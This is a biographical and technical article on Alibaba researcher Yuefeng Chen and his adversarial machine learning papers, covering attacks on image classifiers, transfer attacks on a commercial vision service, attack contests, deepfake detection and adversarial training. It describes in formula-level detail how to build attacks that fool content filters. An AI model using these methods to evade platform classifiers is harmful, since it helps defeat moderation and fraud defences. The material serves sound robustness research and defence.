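# Yuefeng Chen: adversarial machine learning and AI safety research at Alibaba

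## Education, career at Alibaba and regular co-authors

Yuefeng Chen (陈岳峰) is a computer scientist in the security department of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. He works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately make trained models fail and how to build models that resist such attacks. Since 2019 he has co-authored about fifty papers. Most of the earlier ones deal with image models, and in 2021 he co-wrote the reports on two public contests in attacking and defending such models. His new work since 2024 has mostly been on large language models and includes S-Eval, a set of safety tests, and YuFeng-XGuard, a model that screens prompts and answers for risk.

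Alibaba has practical reasons to fund this research. It relies on classifiers to find banned content and counterfeit goods, and people who post them profit if they find an image that the classifiers mislabel. Alibaba also develops the Qwen family of language models, and its *Model Governance* page lists safety evaluation as one phase of the models' development.

The fullest account of Chen's career is a short author note in *MaxMatch* (2022), a paper by Jiang, Li and colleagues on learning from partly labelled images. According to the note, Chen received a master's degree in computer science from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an in 2013. It lists him in 2022 as a Staff Engineer in Alibaba's Security Department, working on "trusted and safe artificial intelligence algorithms", though his title may have changed since. His listed interests were adversarial attack and defence, interpretable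 machine learning and deepfakes. The note does not include the year he joined Alibaba or cover the years from 2013 to 2019.

An earlier paper, *Robust Visual Tracking Using Dynamic Classifier Selection with Sparse Representation* (Chen and Wang, 2019), is almost certainly his. It lists Northwestern Polytechnical University as Chen and Wang's address. They presented the work at a conference in 2012, the year before Chen's degree, and released it as a preprint in March 2019, the same month as his first preprint with Alibaba colleagues.

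The paper is about trackers, programs that follow one object through a video. A tracker of this kind keeps retraining on samples that it has labelled itself. An early mistake therefore enters the training data, and the tracker drifts off its target. Chen and Wang split the labels y into a true part and an error part e, and wrote

y = Φβ + e

where each column of Φ holds the guesses of one simple classifier and β holds the weights. They assumed that only a few labels were wrong, so they looked for a solution in which most entries of β and e are zero, and then kept the classifier with the largest weight. To cope with objects that are partly hidden, they trained five such combinations, one on the whole object and one on each of its halves (top, bottom, left and right). They tested the tracker on 12 difficult video sequences, where it ran at about 15 frames per second. Nobody is attacking anything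 here, and the bad labels are accidents. Still, Chen was already working on models that have to function when part of their data is wrong.

Other researchers share his name, which complicates any count of his papers. The *Yuefeng Chen* page on dblp, the main online bibliography of computer science, merges him with people who infer bank PINs from videos of arm movements, segment images of welding pools, model battle damage to equipment, and work with Man Lan on Chinese-language text processing. Affiliations and co-authors distinguish them from the Alibaba researcher fairly clearly. Automatic profiles are less reliable. Rankless' *Yuefeng Chen* page lists both adversarial robustness research and five papers in pulmonary medicine under a single scholar, so its citation total combines different people's work.

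### The AI governance lab

Some of Chen's recent work appears under the name AAIG, Alibaba's AI governance research group, which the company announced on 13 July 2021. According to Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory* (2021), the lab had 120 researchers, and its subjects included adversarial learning, causal networks, algorithmic fairness and interpretability. A month before the announcement, it had released a benchmark platform for attacks and defences with Tsinghua University.

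Synced also credits the lab with "over 200 AI applications". A Chinese notice of the launch, uSMART's *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, describes these as 200 settings, inside and outside Alibaba, that use one product. This product, Green Net (綠網), detects risky content and had served more than 10,000 business customers. AAIG was thus partly a research lab and partly the engineering team behind a working content filter.

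That product is also the best public clue to how AAIG relates to Alibaba Security. In its author notes, *MaxMatch* lists Yuan He, one of Chen's senior colleagues, in the Security Department and describes his job as content moderation and intellectual property protection. The lab and the department were doing much the same work with some of the same people, so AAIG looks more like a research arm of the department than a separate organisation.

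Neither launch notice names a head of AAIG. An undated staff page, *互联网数据挖掘实验室*, from the Alibaba-Zhejiang University Joint Research Institute of Frontier Technologies, lists Zhao Li as AAIG's chief scientist, specialising in attacks on e-commerce ranking and recommendation systems, but a chief scientist is not necessarily the person in charge. Li has written with Chen on robust vision models.

### Colleagues and partner universities

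Five researchers regularly co-author papers with Chen. The table shows how many papers each has written with Chen, based on dblp's list as of early 2026 and counting a preprint and its published version as one. The counts could be off by one or two because titles sometimes change between versions.

| Co-author | Joint works | Years | Post, or usual place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui Xue | 36 | 2019–2026 | Last author on most of them |
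| Yuan He | 23 | 2019–2025 | Senior Staff Engineer, Alibaba Security (2022) |
| Xiaofeng Mao | 23 | 2019–2025 | First author on nine |
| Xiaodan Li | 19 | 2019–2025 | Algorithm Engineer, Alibaba Security (2022); first author on five |
| Ranjie Duan | 10 | 2021–2026 | First author on four |

In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior person who runs the group. By this convention, Xue appears to be the head of the team, though the author lists alone are not proof. Yuan He, who holds a doctorate from Tsinghua and managed research at Fujitsu before joining Alibaba, ranked one grade above Chen in 2022. His collaboration with Chen seems to have ended earlier than it appears from the table, since their only joint paper from 2025 is the journal version of a February 2023 preprint.

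Mao, Li and Duan led many of the papers. Mao's range from language-guided image editing in 2019 to a toolkit for robust vision in 2025. Li joined soon after completing a master's degree in 2019. Li's first preprint with Chen, from the same year, was on an attack against a simple kind of classifier that labels an input by its nearest neighbours. Duan began with attacks on image models and by 2025 was leading work on the safety of language models.

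Chen is second author on just over half of the Alibaba papers and first author on only one, the report on a 2021 contest. This pattern would fit someone who closely supervises junior researchers or a regular collaborator who does a large share of the experiments. It also makes it risky to credit any single idea in these papers to him alone.

Many of the other co-authors come from three universities. The earliest partner was the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, where Li earned a master's degree. Yuefeng Chen published with Kejiang Chen, Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu of USTC from November 2019 until 2023, mostly on detecting adversarial examples and protecting or checking faces.

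Chen's papers from 2021, the year of the contests, show his connection to Tsinghua, mainly through Jun Zhu and Zhu's doctoral student Yinpeng Dong. Much of the joint work covers the same topics as Dong's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2021).

Zhejiang University is in Alibaba's home city, Hangzhou, and the two have run a joint research institute since at least 2017. The university's researchers become prominent in Chen's work on language models. Kui Ren, whom *FDINet* (2023) lists as dean of the university's School of Cyber Science and Technology, is a co-author of S-Eval. Zhan Qin, a professor there, worked with Chen on a 2025 paper about poisoning the documents that a language model looks up before it answers.

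Funding and internships help to explain these ties. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge support from Alibaba's research intern programme in *Information-containing Adversarial Perturbation for Combating Facial Manipulation Systems*. The programme is one way a student can become first author on a paper with Chen second.

The team works at one of the more productive companies in adversarial machine learning research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts 125 English-language articles on the subject with an Alibaba author between 2019 and 2024. Among companies, only Microsoft (140) and Tencent (128) had more. Tsinghua University (384) and Zhejiang University (341) published far more than any company. Alibaba's articles averaged 59 citations each, more than twice the average for Chinese articles as a whole (26) but below Microsoft's 84.

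About thirty of Chen's papers from those six years concern attacks or robustness. Compared with ETO's total, that would make him an author of roughly a quarter of Alibaba's papers in the field. The two counts follow different rules, so the fraction is approximate, but using the same rules for both would probably not make it small.

### Adversarial examples and the limits on an attacker

Nearly all of this work starts from the adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong while a person still sees it correctly. Kui Ren and Zhan Qin co-wrote a review of the subject, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), before either worked with Chen. It describes such inputs as forgeries that hardly affect human judgement but produce unexpected results in a deep-learning model. Tsinghua University's *Adversarial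 Attacks and Defenses (for Deep Learning)* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that people cannot perceive the added noise.

To turn this into something measurable, researchers usually replace "slightly" with a number. Let x be an image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

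The perturbation bound ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Digital images store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models commonly rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so papers write ε as a fraction of 255. With ε = 16/255, a value of 120 may move only between 104 and 136, while a value of 250 may fall to 234 but rise only to 255. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, use a tighter bound of 4/255 for their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With that bound, a value of 120 could move only between 116 and 124.

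Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them and the attacker can make them all push the same way. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a simple model multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results. An attacker with ε = 16/255, or about 0.063 on the rescaled range, raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. The score moves by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.063, or about 9.4. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.02. Real networks are more complex, but for small changes to the input they behave enough like this model for the same method to work.

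The bound is convenient but does not measure what people notice. A change of 16 steps can appear as a faint texture on a plain wall, while rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels greatly, yet people can still tell what it shows. In *MaxMatch*, Jiang and colleagues avoided pixel bounds for a similar reason. They altered each unlabelled image in several ways meant to preserve its meaning, then trained the model on the version that changed the model's output most.

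An attacker's options also depend on what they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can directly calculate how to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Zhang, Wu and colleagues divide black-box attacks into two kinds in *Adversarial example generation, defense, and application*. A query-based attack sends the target many slightly different inputs and uses the outputs to work out which changes help. A transfer-based attack builds the adversarial example on a substitute model that the attacker controls, then tries it on the target.

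White-box tests show how badly a model can fail, but the black-box setting is closer to what Alibaba faces from outsiders, who can upload pictures to its platform but cannot download its filters. A query-based attacker may need many uploads, which a platform can notice and block, while a transfer-based attacker may need only one if the adversarial example has good transferability. Transferability is the degree to which an example made against one model also fools another.

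Adversarial examples can transfer badly to new systems. Zhu and colleagues used them for defence, adding a perturbation to photographs of faces so that face-editing software would produce a visibly broken picture. Their method succeeded on 98.5% to 100% of a standard set of celebrity photographs against the four editing systems used in training. But it did not stop SimSwap, a face-swapping system they had not trained against, from swapping the face. They had planned for this by hiding a message in the perturbation. In the example they show, they recovered the message from the swapped picture with no wrong bits, so the photograph could still be traced to its source.

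## Attacks on image models, fake detection and public contests, 2019 to 2022

Three years before the work on face photographs, Chen helped to use adversarial examples as a defence against programs that solve captchas. A captcha is a small test, often a distorted word to type, that a website uses to tell people from software. Shopping platforms need them because fraudsters use programs to open fake accounts, guess passwords and buy up discounted stock. By 2020, deep-learning solvers could read many text captchas. A platform that alters the image so that people can still read it but the solver cannot is making an adversarial attack on the fraudster's model.

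Shi, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Text Captcha Is Dead?*, built such a system, called advCAPTCHA, and ran it on an online platform with nearly a billion users. Chen is fifth of the nine authors. The platform couldn't see how the solvers worked internally, so the team used substitute models to make its images. It showed the images to visitors whom the platform's risk system already suspected, then used their answers to infer how the solvers worked and retune the substitutes as the fraudsters changed their software. The altered images significantly reduced how often suspected attackers typed the right answer. These images cannot help against captcha farms, where operators pay people to type the answers, because they are designed to stay readable to people.

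### Three ways to build an attack

A company also needs strong attacks to test its own models, since a weak attack makes a weak model look safe. The usual choice was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes each pixel value by a small step in the direction that raises the model's loss, trimming the total change to within ε each time. By 2020 there were dozens of variants and alternatives, and testers picked and tuned them by hand.

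In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) automated the choice of attacks and joined them into a chain, in which each attack starts from the image the last one produced. In their example, the first attack moves or rotates the image and the second takes a single gradient step. The chain produced a 26% higher error rate than running the two attacks separately and keeping whichever result fooled the model. The first attack seems to help by bringing the image close to the point where the model changes its answer, so the next attack needs to change it less.

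The pool held 32 operations, one of which does nothing, so that a chain can also be short. For every link the search picks an attack, one of eight strengths and one of eight step counts. With the seven operations available for attacks under an ordinary pixel bound, that makes 448 options per link and about 90 million possible chains of three. The authors therefore used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random chains and repeatedly mixes and mutates the better ones. It looks for the chain that minimises

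−(number of images misclassified) + α × (total number of steps),

where α sets how much speed matters. Between links, the program clips or rescales the accumulated change so that the whole chain stays within ε.

The resulting chains beat ten leading attacks on 11 defended models and ran in a sixth of the time taken by AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks. Searching for chains requires white-box access to a model, so the method is more useful to a tester than to an outsider, though chains found on one model also worked well on others.

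*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacks image classifiers by removing detail from a picture, whereas most attacks add a faint pattern. Much like JPEG compression, it splits the image into blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off their strengths, but the rounding is chosen to mislead the classifier rather than to save space. People can recognise a cartoon that keeps little more than outlines, and Duan, Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether networks could still recognise images that had lost far less detail.

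Duan and colleagues found that removing detail from images could fool image models, and that existing defences had more trouble with these images than with ones altered by added noise. This is probably because many defences try to remove added noise, which does not restore missing detail. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) later combined the two approaches in an attack that removes features of the image's own class and adds features of another.

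### Attacks that transfer

The third paper, on the distribution-relevant attack (DRA), was mainly about transferability, unlike the first two. Its first author was Yao Zhu of Zhejiang University, who later led the work on face photographs, and Chen was the second.

An ordinary attack follows the gradient of one substitute, or surrogate, model, and that gradient reflects the model's quirks. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, compared the PGD perturbations that different surrogates gave for the same image and found a correlation of around zero. But different models learn from similar data, so an image that no longer resembles typical pictures of its class should be hard for all of them to classify.

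To move an image that way, the attacker would need the gradient of the data distribution, ∇ₓ log p_D(x|y), which points towards more typical images x of class y. Nobody knows p_D. So the authors retrained the surrogate until its own gradient, ∇ₓ log p_θ(y|x), came closer to the one they wanted. The gap to reduce is

E‖∇ₓ log p_θ(y|x) − ∇ₓ log p_D(x|y)‖².

This still contains the unknown distribution, but integration by parts turns it into

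E‖∇ₓ log p_θ(y|x)‖² + 2E[tr(∇ₓ² log p_θ(y|x))] + constant,

which depends only on the surrogate and a supply of real images. The first term is small when the model's confidence is flat around a real image. The second is small when that confidence curves downwards on all sides. Together they put real images near the peaks of the model's confidence, so that a step downhill is also a step away from realistic examples of the class. After this retraining, the attacker runs ordinary PGD.

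Zhu and colleagues found that retraining the surrogate for DRA lowered its accuracy. By Bayes' rule, ∇ₓ log p(y|x) equals ∇ₓ log p(x|y) − ∇ₓ log p(x), so even a perfect classifier would not normally have the gradient that DRA is meant to produce, and the retraining has to move the surrogate away from good classification. For a ResNet-50 (a common image network), the retraining also takes 20 passes through the ImageNet training set at eight hours each, or about 160 hours on one graphics processor.

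With ε = 16/255 and a ResNet-50 surrogate, DRA fooled a vision transformer, whose design is quite different from ResNet-50's, on 58.46% of images. PGD fooled it on 3.82%, and SGM, the best earlier method, on 18.82%. SGM improves transfer by favouring the gradient that flows through a network's shortcut connections.

DRA succeeded on 63.16% of images against an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked images, while SGM succeeded on 5.40%. Comparing DRA only with SGM slightly overstates its advantage, since an older momentum-based attack reached 17.88% on the same network. The network had also been trained against changes of at most 1, evidently on a scale of 255, while the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16. The result is a good measure of DRA against rival attacks, but it does not show that adversarial training fails against changes of the size it was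 meant to resist.

The researchers then tested the attacks on the commercial service Google Cloud Vision, using 500 images that it had labelled correctly. They made the adversarial examples on their own ResNet-50 and sent the service no trial queries. In the untargeted test, where success meant removing the right label from the service's list, DRA succeeded on 86.6% of images and PGD on 50.6%. In the targeted test, where the service had to return a label the attackers chose, DRA succeeded on 48.6% and PGD on 8.2%. Google's system labelled a hamster and an arctic fox as corn in this test. Even PGD's 50.6% is troubling for a platform that depends on image filters, because it required no special method.

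Many more transfer attacks have appeared since. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred and tested them under the same rules. They found that some failed to beat established baselines, and they suspect unfair comparisons in the original papers. Among the methods that refine the gradient, one called GRA fooled 13 models an average of 67.9% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the older momentum attack. Its rate against one vision transformer was only 46.3%.

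DRA still looks strong beside these results. Its own tests used the same surrogate design, ε and number of steps as the review, and the momentum attack scored about the same in both on Inception-v3 (39.1% and 37.4%). On that network, DRA reached 95.6% and GRA 81.9%. The comparison is only rough because the images differed and GRA needs no retrained surrogate.

### The two contests of 2021

Alibaba ran a public contest on attacking and defending image classifiers in 2019, according to IJCAI's *Alibaba competition* (2019). In early 2021 it organised two more with Tsinghua University and the University of Illinois, alongside a workshop at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Su (2021), in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*, announced a prize pool of $100,000, with $20,000 for first place. The top 20 teams would also get a fast track into Alibaba Security's campus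 recruitment.

One contest kept the perturbation bound and gave entrants white-box access. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, with Chen as ninth author. Entrants wrote attack programs, which the organisers ran against 15 adversarially trained models, 13 for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and two for ImageNet. The perturbation limits were ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The best 100 teams then faced 15 other models, which the organisers kept secret so that nobody could tailor an attack to them. The best 20 of those teams reached a final on 10,000 images from each dataset.

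The score was the average percentage of images that the models got wrong. To keep entrants from winning by sheer computing power, the rules limited them to an average of fewer than 100 gradient calculations per image and a total of three hours on one graphics processor.

More than 1,600 teams took part, and a team called "green hand" won with 51.104. Sixth place scored 50.887. According to the third-placed team, S3L, the scores were so close because the teams were competing over only a tenth of the images. In its tests, about half the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible. The winners therefore dropped images that seemed impossible to attack and used their budget on the others. A score of 51 also overstates how well the attacks worked, because it includes images that the models would have got wrong anyway.

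The winning team developed its method further in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022). Against one large CIFAR-10 defence, the new version used about a sixth of AutoAttack's gradient calculations and reduced accuracy by 0.09 percentage points more. The contest therefore had some lasting benefit for model testing, mostly because it led to thorough tests that need less computation.

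Chen is first author of the report on the other contest, which suggests that he led it. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) argue that real attackers have no reason to respect a pixel bound, so the contest did not impose one. Entrants could change an ImageNet picture in any way that kept its content recognizable to people, and they had only black-box access to the target models.

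Dropping ε changes what counts as a successful attack. Under a small bound, a picture of a dog still shows a dog, so a computer can count any other answer from the model as a mistake. Without the bound, an attacker could paste a cat over the dog and the model would be right to answer "cat", so somebody has to decide what the altered picture shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed an earlier contest without a bound. For an attack to succeed, every human judge had to agree on the class and the model had to be confidently wrong.

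Chen and colleagues used human judges only in the final, because people are slow and expensive. They chose 15,000 images, 15 from each ImageNet class, and used 5,000 in each of three stages. In the first two stages a computer calculated

100 × success rate × naturalness × similarity to the original,

with each factor between 0 and 1. The last two factors came from standard measures that compare images by the features a neural network extracts from them. The similarity factor also stopped entrants from simply submitting a different picture that was already known to fool models. The second stage brought in larger target models and lasted only seven days.

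For the final, five people looked at each successful image beside its original. If most of them thought that the meaning had changed, it scored nothing. Otherwise it earned up to one point, according to their average rating of its quality, so a perfect total would have been 5,000. About 100 teams made 3,007 submissions, and these were the top five:

| Team | Success rate, stage 2 | Machine score, stage 2 | Human score, final | Main idea |
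|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.76% | 74.93 | 2,210 | Use the least noise that works on each image |
| GoodAdv | 76.04% | 57.32 | 2,114 | Put most of the change into fine detail |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.31 | 1,861 | Penalise changes that people would notice |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.27 | 1,816 | Average the gradient over random versions of the image |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.37 | 1,805 | Rotate, resize and pad the image at every step |

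AdvRandom tried up to seven noise levels, from 4/255 to 64/255, stopping at the first that pushed the probability of the right class below 1% on a separate set of models standing in for the unknown target. Its final success rate works out at about 78%. Advers fooled the target on 95.48% of images but finished fourth because its images looked worse. On AdvRandom's quality measure, which runs up to 5, AdvRandom's images averaged 2.85 and those of Advers about 1.9.

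Chen and colleagues attribute GoodAdv's second place to good image quality, but its success rate probably mattered more than they suggest. AdvRandom's team gives the runner-up's average as 2.3. With an average of 2.3 or less, GoodAdv would have had to fool the target on at least 92% of the final images to score 2,114.

The winning total was only 44% of the maximum, which shows how hard it was to fool an unseen model without visibly spoiling the picture. The organisers had removed the limit on pixel changes, but four of the top five teams set their own because small, even noise was still the easiest way to keep a picture recognisable. The contest produced better versions of familiar attacks, but few of the large, visible alterations that Chen and colleagues had described as the greater threat in practice.

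### Detecting edited faces

Chen also worked on detecting deepfakes (pictures or videos in which software has replaced or altered a face). Detectors often do well on the kind of fake they were trained on and badly on others, so defenders face a transfer problem just as attackers do.

In *Spatial-Phase Shallow Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for a trace that most fakes would share. Chen is fourth author, with co-authors from Alibaba and USTC. Most face-editing software produces a small image and enlarges it, which leaves regular patterns that are hard to see. These patterns show up when a Fourier transform breaks the image into waves, particularly in the phase, which records where each wave's peaks fall. The team gave their detector the phase along with the picture. They also removed layers from the network so that it would rely more on small patches of texture and less on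 the face as a whole.

They trained the detector on FaceForensics++, a standard set of edited videos, and measured the chance that it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real face. That chance was about 97% on FaceForensics++ and about 77% on Celeb-DF, a collection of more convincing fakes not used in training. The Celeb-DF result was better than those of the other detectors they compared, but on a platform where almost all faces are real, a detector performing at that level would raise far more false alarms than true ones.

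## Training and testing image models for robustness, 2021 to 2025

Like those deepfake detectors, image classifiers often fail on pictures unlike the ones in their training data. The most direct remedy is to attack the model while it learns and train it on the resulting images. Many researchers regard this method, called adversarial training, as the most effective defence against adversarial examples.

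It has two levels. The inner step looks for the allowed change δ that raises the model's loss most on a training image. The outer step then adjusts the model's weights w to reduce the loss on that altered image. Together they are

minimise over w: E[ max over δ of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where E is the average over the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so programs usually approximate it with a few steps of PGD.

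These steps take a lot of computation because each one needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), Liu, Dong and colleagues used three steps per image, which makes training take roughly four times as much computation as usual. For this reason, they adversarially trained only four of their eight network families. In their 2023 paper, Jia, Chen and colleagues worked on fast adversarial training, a version that needs less computation.

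Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary images. In Liu and colleagues' tests with ε = 4/255, a ResNet-50 correctly labelled 75.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs after normal training but only 66.1% after adversarial training. A company whose filters process mostly ordinary pictures may well decide that this loss of accuracy is too large.

### Better networks and better training examples

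One way around the problem is to find a network that is harder to fool before any adversarial training. Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) looked for one among vision transformers in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*. Chen is third of the eight authors. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information across patches.

The team started from a small transformer, DeiT-Ti, changed one part at a time and retrained it. They then measured its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on pictures altered by FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step.

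| Change to DeiT-Ti | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 22.3% |
| Add convolution, which mixes neighbouring patches, to the feed-forward layers | 73.9% | 31.9% |
| Classify from the average of all patches, without a special summary token | 72.4% | 28.4% |
| Use eight attention heads (parallel sets of attention) | 73.9% | 25.2% |
| Run the last two blocks at lower resolution | 74.8% | 24.3% |
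| Limit attention to local windows | 69.1% | 21.0% |
| Run the first four blocks at higher resolution | 73.4% | 17.0% |
| Remove information about patch positions | 68.3% | 15.8% |

Running the early blocks at higher resolution raised ordinary accuracy by more than a point but cut accuracy under attack by five points, a loss that tests of ordinary accuracy alone would have missed. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in PVT-Small, a published design that had high ordinary accuracy but scored 14.1 points below the plainer DeiT-S under attack.

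They combined the helpful changes into a new network, the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT), and added two techniques. One applies different random distortions to different patches during training. The other changes how attention works. A standard transformer calculates a score for each pair of patches, held in the matrix QKᵀ, and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the vectors it compares. RVT also multiplies each score by a learned weight for that pair of positions:

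Attention = softmax(QKᵀ ⊙ W_p/√d) V

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and V holds the information that the patches pass on. A small weight in W_p reduces the influence between a pair of positions that rarely matters for classification, so noise in an irrelevant part of the picture affects the rest less. With both additions, the mid-sized RVT ranked first on three public leaderboards, one for corrupted photographs, one for sketches, and one for art and other renditions of objects.

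FGSM is a weak attack that takes only one step. An attacker with white-box access would take many steps, and accuracy would probably fall much further, so the table is a better guide to which parts help than to how safe any of these networks would be.

Mao, Chen and several of the same colleagues next tried to improve the training examples. Adversarial training often makes language models more accurate, and they suspected this was because text is discrete. An attack on a sentence has to swap one word or letter for another, which produces the sort of typo people make, whereas an attack on pixels adds a faint pattern that rarely occurs in photographs.

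In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) therefore gave images something like a vocabulary. They used VQGAN, an existing image generator, to convert each small region of a picture into the nearest of 16,384 learned codes and then rebuild the picture from those codes. If Q stands for this conversion and rebuilding, their method, Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT), does the following with each training image x:

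1. Rebuild the image from its codes: x̂ = Q(x).
2. Find the direction that raises the classifier's loss: δ = α∇L(x̂, y), with α normally 0.1.
3. Add this change to the original and rebuild again: x_adv = Q(x + δ).
4. Train the classifier on x_adv.

The change δ, which has no bound ε, pushes some regions towards different codes, so the attack alters the picture's "words". The second step treats x̂ and x as interchangeable to avoid calculating gradients through VQGAN. Without this shortcut, the method would need more than three times the memory and computation of ordinary adversarial training.

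The table gives the scores before and after adding DAT. ImageNet-C contains photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage. Its error score is scaled so that an old network scores 100, and lower is better. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in photographs but keeps the shapes.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
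|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 → 76.52% | 12.19 → 30.66% | 76.70 → 74.16 | 7.38 → 10.80% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.91 → 81.46% | 44.32 → 51.82% | 54.50 → 44.65 | 16.62 → 23.13% |
| ViT-Huge | 86.90 → 87.02% | 60.16 → 63.77% | 33.92 → 31.40 | 26.36 → 32.77% |

All three networks improved on every measure, and the ViT-Huge results on the last two tests were the best reported up to that time. Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to how natural the rebuilt images are. They found that, inside a ResNet-50, DAT's images produced statistics much closer to those of clean images than ordinary adversarial training's images did.

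DAT is better at handling unfamiliar images than at resisting attacks. On the same ViT-B/16, a rival method, AdvProp, reached 72.38% accuracy under FGSM, 20 points more than DAT, but its accuracy on ordinary images was slightly lower than the untreated network's. DAT also depends on a good image generator. When the team replaced VQGAN with the encoder from DALL-E, which rebuilt images less faithfully, ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 75.23%, lower than without DAT.

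### A criticism of the standard defence

*Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats* (ICLR 2023), by Duan, Chen and colleagues, showed that a few features come to dominate the predictions of an adversarially trained model. The effect grows with ε, the l∞ bound on the size of the perturbations used in training. Duan and colleagues argued that this concentration leaves the model exposed if something disturbs those few features. Other researchers had counted it as an advantage because it makes a model's decisions easier to explain.

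They measured the concentration with the Gini value, which economists use for inequality of income. Let φ₁ to φₙ be the influence of each pixel on the model's answer, in rising order. Then

Gini = (1/n) × [n + 1 − 2 × Σ(n + 1 − i)φᵢ / Σφᵢ]

which is 0 if every pixel matters equally and close to 1 if a single pixel decides everything. They then devised two simple attacks on the most influential pixels. One adds random noise to them or replaces them with noise, and the other covers the areas around them with black, grey or white squares.

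Within months, a team at Sun Yat-sen University responded by rerunning the tests on a ResNet-18 with 100 ImageNet classes (Junxi Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023, *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*). Adversarial training raised the Gini value from 0.544 to 0.933. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of about 70% with noise on the influential pixels and about 41% with those pixels covered. An ordinarily trained network did better in both tests.

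In the reply, Junxi Chen and colleagues also offered a partial remedy, which rewarded the network during adversarial training for spreading its attention over an image as an ordinarily trained network does. This cut the error rate to about 10% under noise and 24% under covering. The strongest version raised accuracy on unattacked images from 70.74% to 72.18% but lowered accuracy under adversarial attack from 33.28% to 31.20%.

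The weakness did not appear on CIFAR-100, a set of very small pictures, where the adversarially trained network handled both disturbances better than the ordinary one. With black squares, its error rate was 40.48%, compared with 56.17% for the ordinary network.

The method of Duan and colleagues has limited use as an attack, because finding the influential pixels normally requires white-box access. It also changes those pixels by far more than ε, which adversarial training was not designed to resist. A result in the reply is more worrying for everyday use. On the ImageNet pictures, noise on randomly chosen pixels also hurt the adversarially trained network more than the ordinary one. Bad cameras and poor connections can damage images in this way without any attacker.

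### Tests with edited and unfamiliar pictures

If a model's resistance to small pixel changes does not carry over to other disturbances, a company needs separate tests for those disturbances. Two test sets from 2023 cover changes that are easy to see but should not confuse anyone.

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited one attribute of a photograph at a time. Their program cuts out the object, fills the gap behind it, and uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to blend the object into a new setting. It can make the background simpler or busier, or resize, move or rotate the object. The team applied 11 edits to each of 4,352 photographs, producing 47,872 test images in 373 animal classes. Chen is a corresponding author of the paper, which often indicates a leading role.

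Seven common networks lost an average of 9.23 percentage points of accuracy when the background became busier, and 18.34 points when the animal shrank to 5% of the picture. The largest average loss, about 28 points, occurred when the program generated backgrounds to mislead a classifier. Moving the animal to a random place lowered accuracy by about 23 points, but Li and colleagues made these images from the ones with shrunken animals, so the move itself accounts for only about 4 points. Running a photograph through the diffusion model without any intended change lowered accuracy by 2 points or less, so the editing process explains little of the loss.

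Adversarial training made a ResNet-50 less robust to the edits. Its accuracy fell by 18.99 points on average, compared with 15.72 for the ordinary version, and it had started from a lower accuracy. Li and colleagues had more success fixing a specific fault that the test had revealed. They randomly swapped the backgrounds of 8,781 training images, and a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose from 77.48% to 79.00%.

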